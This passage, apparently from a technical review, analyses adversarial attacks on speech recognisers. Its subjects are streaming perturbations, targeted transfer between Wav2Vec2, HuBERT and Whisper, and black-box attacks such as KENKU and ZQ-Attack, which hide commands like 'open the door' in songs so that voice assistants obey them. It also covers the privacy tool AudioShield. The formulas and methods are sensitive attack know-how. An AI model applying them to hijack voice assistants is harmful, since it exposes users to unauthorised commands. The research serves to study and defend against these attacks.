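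$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(x_t + g_\theta(x_{t-r-d}),\, y_t)\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the speech up to time *t* and $y_t$ its transcript. Because many continuations are possible, the network has to settle on a sound that does damage whichever one comes. All the slow optimisation happens in training. Afterwards, each new piece of sound takes 14 milliseconds to compute.

The table gives WERs on LibriSpeech with the perturbation's amplitude limited to 0.8% of the speech's peak, which is 42 dB below it.

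| Attack | DeepSpeech | Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Random noise | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| PGD on past speech, applied to later speech | 20.5% | 44.4% |
| Predicted perturbation | 80.2% | 28.0% |
| PGD on the whole recording | 100.9% | 94.5% |

The network was trained only against DeepSpeech, so its 28.0% on Wav2Vec2 is a transfer result. In both PGD rows, the perturbations were computed on the model being attacked.

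Chiquier and colleagues swapped perturbations between recordings to test how much the network adapts to each one. The WER on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2% to 35.0%, so most of the effect came from fitting the sound to the speaker's words. But a swapped perturbation still tripled the normal error rate, so the network had also learned something close to a universal perturbation. Long words were the easiest to disrupt. Very common words such as "the" and "they" mostly survived, but they matter less for privacy because they carry little information.

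People transcribing the attacked speech made only 4% more errors. The only evidence from real rooms is a few example transcripts. The network in the main experiments always received clean speech, but a working device would have to pick out the speaker's voice over its own noise.

### Adding a forecast of the words

Semantic Gambit, the attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* (June 2026), generates its perturbation from text as well as sound. Wav2Vec2, the model under attack, transcribes the first one to four seconds of a sentence. Llama 3 8B, an open language model, then continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens. A small network combines the audio, the transcript and the continuation into a three-second perturbation at 20 dB SNR.

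The attack worked best after one second of listening, raising Wav2Vec2's WER from 2.05% to 35.63%. This result assumes that the perturbation is ready the instant the listening ends, but producing it took 0.66 seconds on average on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and the language model took up nearly all of that time. *Hearing the Unspoken* also reports results for delays of half a second and one second, which the table averages over the four listening times.

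| Attack on Wav2Vec2 | No delay | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Same network without text | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| PGD | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage, rebuilt | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |

Even the fastest run took 0.56 seconds, so only the last column describes an attack this system could have carried out. Adding text gained about three points in that column, compared with twelve with no delay. Individual results at that delay ranged from 11% to 19%. Each network was trained only once, and the order of the methods changes from one setting to the next, so a three-point gap could be due to chance in training. A faster language model would bring the attack's results closer to those in the first column.

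Semantic Gambit did beat PGD, which had the full audio and the correct transcript, but the comparison is misleading. PGD could alter only the same three seconds, and it stopped after 40 steps. It could have produced any perturbation that the network did, within the same window and at the same loudness. It did worse either because it had not found the best perturbation available or because the loss it was raising did not track the word error rate closely. In both cases, the result is evidence that the baseline was weak, not that forecasting helps. When Chiquier and colleagues let PGD alter whole recordings, it reached 94.5% on another version of Wav2Vec2, probably with a much fainter perturbation.

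The rebuilt Neural Voice Camouflage was also limited to three seconds. The original ran to the end of the sentence and reached 28.0% on Wav2Vec2 without being trained on it. The claimed threefold improvement over earlier streaming attacks holds only under the three-second limit.

The attack alters only a short window of each sentence, so all these figures depend on sentence length. In the best setting, the median WER was 93.3% for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones.

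It is also unclear whether the forecast makes the attack stronger. When the researchers replaced it with the words that Wav2Vec2 transcribes from the clean window, the WER in the best setting fell from 35.6% to 23.5%, so the attack's strength evidently doesn't come from guessing the words correctly. The version without text lacked both the forecast and the transcript of the words already spoken, so the gain could come from either. This would be worth testing because the transcript takes only 6 milliseconds to produce. If it accounts for most of the benefit, an attacker could drop the language model and avoid nearly all of the delay.

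### Transfer from Wav2Vec2 to HuBERT and Whisper

*Hearing the Unspoken* also tested the perturbations on models that were not used to train them. HuBERT is another CTC model with self-supervised pretraining, and its normal WER on these recordings is about 2%. Perturbations made for Wav2Vec2 raised it to as much as 19.05%, and to 11.3% on average over all listening times and delays. With perturbations made for HuBERT, Wav2Vec2's average WER was 8.4%.

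Many of these attacks do not need to predict what the speaker will say. The universal perturbation made for Wav2Vec2 raised HuBERT's word error rate to 8.5% on average, so the two models seem to share weaknesses that a fixed sound can exploit.

None of the attacks had a useful effect on Whisper small. Its normal WER was about 4%, and it rose to 4.4% on average with Semantic Gambit's perturbations and 4.6% with the universal perturbation. In at least half the recordings, Whisper correctly transcribed every word in the attacked three seconds. Training the attack on HuBERT instead, or giving it the real words in place of a forecast, made no difference.

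The researchers attribute this to Whisper's architecture. Its decoder can use context to repair a damaged stretch of speech, and it takes a spectrogram as input, while the other two models take raw samples. But Whisper was also trained on far more varied, transcribed speech, and the experiment varied all of these together, so it doesn't show which one matters. Whisper's resistance here applies only to perturbations made for other models, since prefixes computed on Whisper itself control it more than nine times out of ten. *Hearing the Unspoken* suggests training one network against Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper together, but leaves that to future work.

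## Wav2Vec2 and transfer between open models

Attacks computed on one image classifier often work on another, even when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In speech recognition, untargeted attacks transfer fairly often, but for years nobody could reliably use transfer to make a second model output a chosen sentence, even when that model was nearly identical to the first. In 2022, perturbations computed on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT made several other models output at least half of the attacker's chosen words.

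### No transfer between copies of DeepSpeech

For their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that gave the attacker almost every advantage. They trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then chose 98 test recordings that all the models transcribed correctly and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on each for 1,000 steps, with 11 target phrases such as "open the door" and "browse to evil website". The attack produced 17,243 files that fooled the model they were crafted on. None made any other model output the target phrase, which never appeared even among those models' ten most probable transcripts.

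Copies trained with the same seed resisted just as well. PGD, which the group added because it can make the surrogate more confident in the target, also failed, with no successes in 239,968 files. (That total leaves out 64,293 files for "open the door" listed in the same table.)

Many of the files were successive versions of the same attack, so the number of files makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The first test had only 1,078 pairs of recording and phrase. Even so, no successes in 1,078 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

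Abdullah and colleagues then tried the easiest target they could, the transcript that the model already ranked second. For "Mary had a little lamb", that might be "Mary belittled a lamb". These attacks transferred 6.5% of the time when the surrogate produced the target with low confidence and 40% when it did so with high confidence, which required a louder perturbation. With the third-ranked transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. Targeted transfer between the copies was therefore possible, but only for targets close to the original sentence.

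The survey attributes the failed transfer to the graphics processors used for training. Their calculations vary slightly from run to run, so two models trained with the same seed still end up with different parameters. This explains why the copies differed, but not why the attacks failed on them. In a later test by the same group, five image classifiers trained with identical settings also differed, agreeing on only 89% of handwritten digits, yet every targeted attack transferred between them.

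Chen and colleagues, who blame failed transfer on weak targets rather than on the recognisers, did get some phrases to transfer. They attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.0 using Yakura and Sakuma's method for making attacks that survive playback, with two-second song clips and ten commands. "Where is my car" transferred to versions 0.2.0 and 0.3.0 in 140 of 141 files. "How is the weather" and "open the front door" transferred in about one file in six, and "open the website" and "turn off the light" never did. The other five commands produced only fragments.

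Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the ten most probable transcripts. Abdullah and colleagues also checked the ten most probable transcripts and found no successes, so the looser rule does not explain the disagreement. The loudness of the perturbation might explain it, since the SNR was only 4 to 12 dB. The 141 files were also all versions of one attack on one clip, so they show only that one phrase can transfer.

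The timing of the forced words may matter too. In four-second clips, the attack stretched "weather" to about twice its natural length. In the two-second clips, which gave the best results, the timing was closer to synthesised speech. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that a target transfers better when the perturbation contains something like the real sound of the words.

### Six factors, changed one at a time

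Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to find out which parts of a recogniser prevent targeted attacks from transferring. They could not use full-size DeepSpeech for this because transfer stayed at 0% whatever they removed. Instead, they built a toy recogniser with about 250,000 parameters that recognised only the spoken digits one to nine. It computed MFCCs, passed them through a recurrent layer (which carries information from frame to frame), and output a character for each frame.

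They trained five copies with the same seed, attacked each one, and tested the resulting 4,050 files on the other four. The targeted transfer rate was 42%. They then changed one part of the design at a time and trained five new copies for each change.

| Change to the toy recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
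| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

The last row has a simple explanation. If each word transfers with probability *p*, independently of the others, a target of *n* words transfers with probability

$$P \approx p^n$$

Multiplying the 42% rate for one digit across four digits gives 3%, close to the measured 4%. The study describes this drop as the effect of a single extra word, but the recordings went from one digit to four. With a 30-word vocabulary, the measured rate for one word was 19%, so a three-word phrase such as "open the door" would transfer about 0.7% of the time. LibriSpeech has hundreds of thousands of different words, so the rate for a full-size recogniser should be even lower. Long targets and a large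 vocabulary could therefore explain most of the failure on DeepSpeech.

The result for a single label supports the same conclusion. A recogniser that outputs a character for every frame can get a few frames wrong and turn "cat" into "hat", which spoils the target. An attack on a model that makes only one decision per recording has far fewer ways to fail.

The image result is harder to interpret because Abdullah and colleagues flattened each picture into 16,384 numbers and ran it through the audio pipeline, including the MFCC step, which makes little sense for a picture. Every attack transferred between the image classifiers with a normal design for images, although those tests also used smaller pictures and a different attack. The audio pipeline seems a more likely obstacle to transfer than sound itself.

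Transfer stayed level with MFCCs but fell without them, from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, presumably because the perturbation became increasingly specific to the surrogate. Abdullah and colleagues infer that MFCCs smooth the input, which helps the model learn decisions that are harder to disturb.

The attacks in this study had no fixed limit on loudness, so the percentages may overstate how often faint perturbations transfer. The toy experiments also never combined two changes. The group trained full-size recognisers without recurrent layers on LibriSpeech, and no attacks transferred between them, although the transfer rate in the toy version was 88%. They concluded that existing attacks were unlikely to transfer between real recognisers and produce chosen text, because any general-purpose recogniser must handle sequences, long sentences and a large vocabulary.

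### The first exception

In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) compared recurrent models, Transformers and three versions of Wav2Vec2, all trained on LibriSpeech. They tested untargeted transfer with PGD at 25 dB SNR and targeted transfer with Carlini and Wagner's attack. For the targeted attack, a low WER means the attack succeeded.

| Surrogate and victim | Untargeted: WER against the correct text | Targeted: WER against the attacker's text |
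|---|---|---|
| Recurrent CTC to recurrent encoder-decoder | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer CTC to recurrent encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent CTC to Transformer encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| Wav2Vec2 base (960 h) to base (100 h) | 80% | 48% |
| Wav2Vec2 base (100 h) to base (960 h) | 84% | 61% |
| Wav2Vec2 base (960 h) to large | 46% | 91% |
| Wav2Vec2 large to base (960 h) | 37% | 63% |

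The two recurrent models in the first row share an encoder. The untargeted attack ruined the second model's transcript, but hardly any of the target sentence transferred. An attack can therefore badly corrupt another model's transcript without giving the attacker control over its wording.

The two Wav2Vec2 base models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The 2020 survey had already named such pairs as a likely exception, and *TransferBreaker* later studied them. Transfer from Wav2Vec2 large to base was more surprising, because the two differ in size and did not start from the same weights. Roughly a third of the attacker's words transferred from large to base, but hardly any did from base to large.

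Recurrent models may be better surrogates than they appear, because Olivier and Raj's targeted attack was also less effective when computed directly on them. It succeeded on 91% of recordings for the recurrent CTC model at 23 dB SNR, compared with 100% for the Transformers and Wav2Vec2 at 32 to 40 dB.

Olivier and Raj also computed an untargeted attack on the pretrained base model alone, without using any transcripts, by pushing its internal representation away from that of the clean speech. At 20 dB SNR, this raised the WER of the two fine-tuned copies to 82% and 96%, but raised the large model's WER to only 10%.

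### A chosen sentence on other models

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) followed this up with an attack designed to transfer. Abdullah had also led the two studies that found so little transfer. The team took 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each a real sentence of similar length as its target, such as "what can this mean she said to herself".

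The attack modifies Carlini and Wagner's method to keep the perturbation from becoming too specific to one model. It sums the losses of two surrogates, Wav2Vec2 Large and HuBERT Large, and keeps the limit on the perturbation fixed, at about 30 dB SNR on average, instead of shrinking it after each success. The attack runs for 10,000 steps and selects the version that works best on a third self-supervised model, Data2Vec Base.

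They also left dropout on. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, and users normally turn it off afterwards. With it on, the perturbation has to work on a slightly different surrogate at every step. Without dropout, the attack succeeded faster on the surrogate but did worse on other models, although the published comparison covers only one recording.

The table shows results for nine of the 12 models that played no part in computing the attack.

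| Victim | Audio used for self-supervised pretraining | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | 60,000 h of audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | 960 h of audiobooks | 66.0% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base | 960 h of audiobooks | 55.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 960 h of audiobooks | 50.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
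| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN (recurrent) | None | 5.9% | 86.4% |

Targeted success here means

$$\max\big(1 - \text{WER}(\text{output},\, \text{target}),\; 0\big)$$

so the 80.9% is a measure of words, not of sentences. HuBERT XLarge got about four in five of the attacker's words right, which leaves open how many whole sentences it produced. Untargeted success is simply the WER against the correct text, capped at 100%.

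The targeted success rate also depends on an external language model, which Olivier and colleagues used wherever one was available. Without it, the rate for HuBERT XLarge was 63.9%. Across nine models, including the three used in the attack, the language model raised targeted success by 8 to 17 points because it corrected half-formed target sentences into proper English.

A louder perturbation, at 22 dB, raised targeted success to 95.5% on HuBERT XLarge and 86.4% on Data2Vec Large. Success was below 4% on the models without self-supervised pretraining, so the attack had not failed on them because the perturbation was too quiet.

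Those models were much less resistant to untargeted attacks. SpeechBrain's Transformer had an error rate of over 90%. In Olivier and Raj's comparison, an untargeted attack from one supervised Transformer raised another model's WER to only 14%, even though the perturbation was louder. The use of two surrogates and much longer optimisation may explain the difference. It is harder to explain why a louder perturbation lowered the untargeted rate on SpeechBrain's Transformer from 91% to 76%.

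### Pretraining or architecture?

Wav2Vec2 takes raw samples instead of MFCCs and uses a Transformer instead of recurrent layers. It therefore lacks two of the six obstacles from the toy experiments, where removing them raised transfer to 60% and 88%. It still outputs long sequences from an open vocabulary. The new results could come from the architecture, the pretraining, or both.

Olivier and colleagues tested this by comparing Wav2Vec2 models with and without pretraining. Each attack used one surrogate and 1,000 steps. They measured targeted success in characters rather than words and counted anything above 20% as a partial success. The ranges below cover surrogates fine-tuned or trained from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed speech, and exclude pairs that started from the same pretrained weights.

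| Attack computed on | Success on pretrained models | Success on models without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 25–47% | 7–11% |
| Models without pretraining | 2–4% | 19–23% |

The models without pretraining also lack MFCCs and recurrent layers, yet attacks between them transferred few characters and no words, so removing those two obstacles is evidently not enough for attacks to transfer well. Transfer was best when both models had been pretrained and worst when only one had.

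The models without pretraining were also much less accurate, with WERs of 9.1% and 11.3%, which might have made them respond differently. To test this, Olivier and colleagues included a pretrained base model fine-tuned on only ten hours of transcripts, which had a WER of 11.1%. Attacks computed on the two large pretrained models reached about 43% on it, so low accuracy does not explain why the models without pretraining resisted the attacks. But attacks computed on the ten-hour model reached only 13% and 6% on the large models, so a good surrogate apparently has to be accurate as well as pretrained.

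These simpler attacks also show that the main result depended heavily on the stronger method. With Wav2Vec2 Large as the only surrogate, no separately pretrained model output more than 17.5% of the target words. HuBERT Large was a better surrogate, but its highest rate, 55%, was against a larger version of the same model.

Attacks transferred little between models that shared an architecture but had no pretraining, so a shared architecture alone was not enough. The experiments cannot show whether pretraining alone would be enough, because all the self-supervised models have almost the same architecture, with convolutional layers on raw samples, a Transformer and character outputs.

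Pretraining the surrogate and victim on the same kind of audio also seems helpful, but not essential, for transfer. The surrogates were trained on audiobooks, as were the six victims on which targeted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time. Against the Wav2Vec2 model pretrained on Common Voice, targeted attacks succeeded only 19.7% of the time, or 36.1% with the louder perturbation.

The abstract of *Watch What You Pretrain For* calls self-supervised learning "the main cause" of the transfer. A 2023 version of the work, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, calls it "a major cause", which is closer to what the experiments support.

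### The shared-features explanation

Olivier and colleagues suggest that a perturbation transfers when two models rely on the same features of the sound. Their explanation builds on work on images, in which networks learned patterns that predict the right label but that tiny changes to the image can disrupt. If two networks have learned the same fragile pattern, a perturbation that disrupts it will cause both to fail. A longer or more precise target depends on more of these patterns at once, so the two models need to share more of them.

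They first tested the second part of this idea on images. The attacker had to control an image classifier's top *k* labels, in order. With *k* = 1, more than 30% of the attacks transferred to another network. As *k* grew, transfer dropped to about 10%, the level of chance, while success on the surrogate stayed above 95%.

For speech, they chose an easier target, which was to add the single word "But" to the start of the transcript. They trained five small recognisers on LibriSpeech with different seeds and no self-supervised pretraining. On average, 18% of the attacks transferred, with rates between 11% and 28% for individual pairs. This agrees with the 2020 result for second-ranked transcripts. Supervised recognisers share enough weaknesses for a word to transfer, but not a sentence. If each word transferred independently at 18%, a five-word target would transfer about once in 5,000 attempts.

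Self-supervised pretraining could increase the overlap. Speech contains the same information several times over, so people can follow it even with most frequencies filtered out. Two recognisers trained only on transcripts may therefore rely on different cues. A model that has to predict hidden stretches of audio needs to learn far more of what the audio contains, so two such models should have more features in common. Olivier and colleagues did not measure this overlap and present this part as a hypothesis.

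Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, looked for the overlap more directly, with an untargeted attack. They computed the gradients of several speech encoders with respect to the same audio, scaled each to length one, and extracted the direction that the gradients have most in common. If $g_k$ is the scaled gradient of encoder *k*, that direction is

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_k (g_k \cdot v)^2$$

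For four encoders, the sum is 4 if all the gradients lie along one line and 1 if they are all at right angles to each other. On 30 recordings, HuBERT's WER was 155% with a perturbation along the shared direction alone, 192% with the full attack, and 26% with what remained after removing the shared part. In a related test, random noise with the same energy as the full perturbation produced a WER of about 10%.

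Most of the damage to HuBERT thus came from a direction that it shares with other encoders. But Zhang and colleagues computed the attack partly on HuBERT, so this test does not show that the direction works on a model that wasn't used to compute it. The attack also affected the encoders very differently. The similarity between clean and attacked speech, where 1 means identical, fell to 0.08 in HuBERT's last layer but only to 0.85 in Whisper's.

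Other work suggests that the shared features are fairly basic properties of sound. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) altered audio to make DeepSpeech2 transcribe it as a chosen phrase. They added a second objective that pulled the audio's WavLM features towards those of a real recording of the phrase. Features from WavLM's lower layers, which represent sound more than meaning, worked better than those from its higher layers.

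With the extra objective, the share of recordings in which Whisper large-v3 got more than half the characters wrong rose from 29.5% to 60%, while the SNR barely changed, at about 9 dB. This supports Chen and colleagues' argument that a perturbation should contain something like the target's real sound. However, Jin and colleagues counted only untargeted success on Whisper, so the result does not show that the chosen phrase transferred. The perturbation is also easy to hear at 9 dB.

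Liao and colleagues altered a recording's self-supervised WavLM features until Whisper small transcribed it incorrectly. They then converted the features back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates audio from features. HuBERT had a WER of 39.8% on the resulting recordings and Wav2Vec2 had one of 42.1%, while most perturbations added to the waveform in the usual way had little effect on either model. The transfer was again untargeted. Some of the errors may come from the vocoder, which regenerates the whole recording instead of adding a faint sound to it.

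Studies disagree about which self-supervised model, Wav2Vec2 or HuBERT, is the better surrogate. *Hearing the Unspoken* found that its untargeted attacks, which barely affected Whisper, transferred better from Wav2Vec2 to HuBERT than in the reverse direction. It suggests that Wav2Vec2's training to tell true sounds from decoys produces weaknesses that other models are more likely to share. Olivier and colleagues found the opposite for targeted attacks between the same two large models. Attacks from HuBERT produced 72% of the target text's characters on Wav2Vec2, while those from Wav2Vec2 produced 49% on HuBERT.

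The untargeted difference may simply reflect the greater strength of the attack computed on Wav2Vec2. That attack produced a WER of up to 35.6% on Wav2Vec2 itself, compared with at most 25.2% for HuBERT's attack on HuBERT. In three of the four settings without a delay, both attacks kept a similar share of their added errors when transferred to the other model, between 37% and 52%, so Wav2Vec2's advantage as a surrogate in those settings came mostly from its stronger attack.

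## Attacks on commercial recognisers without access to the model

An attacker can look for a surrogate that resembles the victim only if they know something about how the victim's developers trained it. Companies that sell speech recognition, such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba, rarely publish their models. A customer uploads a recording and receives text, sometimes with a confidence score. Some attackers send many altered recordings to the service and use the results to improve the attack. Others prepare the attack entirely on surrogates.

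### Learning from a service's output

An attacker without the model's parameters can still estimate a gradient by trial and error. They add random noise to the recording, check whether the score for the target phrase rises or falls, and repeat. If *S* is the score, $u_1, \ldots, u_m$ are random noise signals and σ sets their size, then

$$\nabla_\delta S(x+\delta) \approx \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[S(x+\delta+\sigma u_i)-S(x+\delta-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

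Each noise sample gets a positive weight if it raises the score and a negative weight if it lowers it. Each estimate takes 2*m* queries, and it is rough because four seconds of audio has 64,000 samples to adjust. The attack needs a new estimate at every step.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that an early query-based attack needed about 300,000 queries and a later one about 100,000. Devil's Whisper, from 2020, needed only about 1,500 because it used the service's output to train a local imitation of the recogniser, then attacked the imitation. All three attacks depend on the service returning a confidence score with its transcript. Occam, from 2021, needed only the transcript but took about 10,000 queries. Sending thousands of nearly identical recordings costs money, and a service can easily notice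 them.

### KENKU: a few queries to set one number

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KENKU*, designed an attack that needs only the returned text and does nearly all its work offline. The attacker takes a song *x* and a synthesised recording *y* of the command, and solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\text{MFCC}(x+\delta) - \text{MFCC}(y)\|_2 + \lambda \|\delta\|_2$$

The first term moves the song's features closer to those of the spoken command, and the second keeps the perturbation quiet. Neither term involves a recogniser. The attack assumes that MFCCs capture the information any recogniser needs from speech, but not that the service uses them. Each file took about 30 seconds to compute.

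The attacker queries the service to choose λ and to check the finished files. A small λ makes the command easier for the recogniser to pick up, but also louder. Wu and colleagues used binary search on ten commands to choose a value between 10 and 100. They give no exact query count, but narrowing that range to a width of one takes about seven halvings, so ten commands would need roughly 70 queries. The same λ then worked for other commands on that service.

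All ten commands succeeded on services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK, at an average SNR of 12 dB. Playback through a loudspeaker was less reliable. Across Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, the success rate was 60% at 10 centimetres and 17% at 1 metre, even with three attempts per file.

Two listening tests gave different results on whether people can hear the commands. In Wu and colleagues' own test of KENKU, with 50 listeners per clip, 16% of the responses reported someone talking in the song and 3% identified the command within two plays. When Fang and colleagues played KENKU clips to 38 people through a laptop's loudspeakers, those figures were 94% and 64%. The SNR was about the same in both tests. Fang and colleagues' listeners heard ten clips from each of three attacks, so any repeated commands would have become easier to guess. The two groups may also have produced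 clips of different quality.

### ZQ-Attack: no queries at all

Fang and colleagues designed ZQ-Attack for attackers who cannot test anything on the service. It also hides a command in a song, starting from a synthesised voice speaking the command. The program searches for the place in the song and the lowest volume at which four surrogates all transcribe the voice correctly. It then adjusts the sound to make it less noticeable while preserving the transcript.

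The surrogates are small public models, two convolutional and two based on Transformers. Fang and colleagues chose this mixture because convolutional networks mainly respond to local patterns, while Transformers use more context. The program goes through the surrogates in random order. If $\delta_0$ is the current perturbation and $L_j$ is the loss of surrogate *j*, then, leaving out some added random noise,

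$$\delta_j = \delta_0 - \alpha \, \frac{1}{j} \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \nabla L_j(x+\delta_i)$$

The program averages each surrogate's gradient over the perturbations it has already adjusted for the earlier surrogates, which favours changes that work for several models together. It then averages the results from all four surrogates and mixes that average with $\delta_0$ to start the next round.

ZQ-Attack succeeded with all ten commands on Microsoft Azure, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI's service, at an average SNR of 21.9 dB. It also succeeded with all ten on each of 16 open models, on Whisper large-v3, and on Siri and Alexa from about 10 centimetres away. One of the four commercial services, OpenAI's, was running Whisper large-v2, which is publicly available.

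These perfect scores overstate what an attacker could expect from one attempt. A command counted as a success if at least one file made the service output it exactly, and the attack can produce a new candidate file at every step. On the 16 open models, 65% of the files worked on average. An attacker who can't query the service would not know which files work. The SNR reported for a given command also differs between services, although the method does not depend on the service. The researchers must therefore have selected or averaged the files after seeing which ones worked.

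The ensemble of surrogates may matter less than the attack's starting point. With a single surrogate, ZQ-Attack still succeeded on 81% of commands, though with perturbations about 5 dB louder. More accurate recognisers were also easier to fool. Both results make sense if the attack works largely by hiding real speech in the music, since a better recogniser picks up fainter speech. When people listened over headphones, 46% of responses reported background speech and 23% identified the command after two plays.

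### Changing one word in a sentence

KENKU and ZQ-Attack put a short command into a song. In *TransAudio*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead tried to delete, insert or replace one word in ordinary speech. Their attack alters the part of the recording that contains the word, then adjusts the whole sentence to keep the rest of the transcript the same.

On English recordings, the attack deleted the chosen word in 80% of cases on Google's service, 78% on Tencent's and 77% on Alibaba's. Inserting a word worked in only 11% to 26% of cases, and replacing one in 3% to 6%. Replacement is harder than deletion because the attacker must make the original word unrecognisable and also get an unknown model to transcribe another word in its place. The deletion figures may overstate the attack's success, because Qi and colleagues counted any transcript without the word as a success and did not report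 how much of the rest of the sentence these services still transcribed correctly.

### Faint perturbations from small public models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, measured how well much fainter, untargeted perturbations transfer between models. They used two small Whisper models and three sizes of Speech2Text, an encoder-decoder without self-supervised pretraining. They compared PGD with three variants. MI-FGSM carries momentum from earlier steps, and VMI-FGSM also corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points. SAGO leaves the silence before and after the speech unchanged. The table gives word error rates for PGD, MI-FGSM ("with momentum") and SAGO on 500 LibriSpeech recordings at an average SNR of 30 dB.

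| Surrogate and victim | No attack | PGD | With momentum | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny to Whisper base | 4.5% | 43.8% | 56.0% | 48.1% |
| Whisper base to Speech2Text large | 3.1% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Speech2Text large to Whisper base | 4.5% | 14.2% | 19.5% | 29.7% |
| Speech2Text large to Speech2Text medium | 3.3% | 46.7% | 50.7% | 62.4% |

Random noise, music and babble at the same level had almost no effect. Perturbations transferred much better within a model family than between families, but with SAGO, those from Speech2Text still raised Whisper base's error rate more than sixfold. An attacker can therefore use one small public model to make faint perturbations that cause errors in an unrelated model.

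The reason SAGO helps is not obvious. The limit applies to each sample separately, so leaving the silent parts alone does not allow a louder perturbation elsewhere, and plain PGD could have found the same perturbation. Perhaps PGD relies partly on sounds in the opening silence that affect only the surrogate, as the muting sounds for Whisper did, but Gao and colleagues did not test this. They also report no listening test, and some of their figures are identical for two different sets of recordings, which suggests a copying error.

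### Why low-level features should transfer better

A recogniser's final output depends heavily on its developers' choices, such as the set of tokens, the style of the training transcripts and the decoder. An attack aimed at that output can succeed by exploiting a peculiarity that no other network shares. The early layers mostly respond to basic patterns in the sound, such as the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. Every recogniser has to use these patterns in some form, so a change that makes the audio resemble another phrase in the early layers should mislead several models.

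Jin and colleagues built their March 2025 attack with WavLM features on this reasoning. They added the WavLM term to the loss of an existing attack, $L_{\text{adv}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \beta\big(1 - \cos(E(x+\delta),\, E(x_t))\big)$$

Here *E* computes features in a lower layer of WavLM, $x_t$ is a real recording of the target phrase, and the cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. The table shows the share of 200 recordings for which a service got more than half the characters wrong.

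| Attack computed on DeepSpeech2 | Alibaba | iFLYTEK | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 12.5% | 26.0% | 8.8 dB |
| The same with WavLM features | 38.5% | 62.0% | 8.8 dB |
| FAAG, a faster attack | 5.0% | 20.5% | 15.0 dB |
| The same with WavLM features | 27.5% | 41.0% | 13.1 dB |

The first pair is better evidence because the SNR hardly changed. With FAAG, the added term increased the perturbation's energy by more than half, so some of the gain may come from the louder noise.

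The advantage of WavLM's lower layers over its higher ones supports this explanation, but Jin and colleagues tested it on only one victim, Whisper large-v3. WavLM features also worked better than MFCCs, which involve no learning, so the most basic description of the sound was not the best. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that the second phrase partly drowns out the first, since at 9 dB the perturbation has more than a third of the speech's amplitude. Mixing in the second recording at the same level without optimisation would test this, but the published results do not include that control.

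### AudioShield: protecting callers from automatic transcription

Perturbations can also protect callers from automated eavesdropping. Someone who intercepts thousands of phone calls cannot listen to them all, but can transcribe them automatically and search the text. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presented AudioShield, which alters a caller's speech before it leaves their device. Three of the researchers had also worked on the attack with WavLM features.

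AudioShield has to work on any sentence and on a recogniser it has never queried. Earlier universal perturbations added a fixed noise to the recording, which had to be loud to be effective. AudioShield instead passes the speech through VITS, a speech synthesis model. VITS's encoder *E* turns the speech into an internal code, AudioShield adds a fixed perturbation δ to that code, and the decoder *D* turns the result back into sound:

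$$x' = D(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \max_n |\delta_n| \le \tau$$

Jin and colleagues trained δ on 500 LibriSpeech recordings, with DeepSpeech2 as the only surrogate. They optimised δ to make DeepSpeech2 transcribe every recording as the same phrase, such as "open the door", and to align δ with the code of that phrase spoken aloud. (The paper describes the alignment as minimising the similarity between the two, but the explanation only makes sense if training increases it.) In use, AudioShield only has to make the transcript wrong. A caller's device can hold several perturbations, each trained with a different phrase, and pick one at random.

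The researchers tested AudioShield on 2,000 recordings from another corpus, VCTK, and counted a recording as protected if the recogniser got at least half the characters wrong. Qwen-Audio and MooER are built on large language models.

| Recogniser | Protected | Word error rate | Protected by the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
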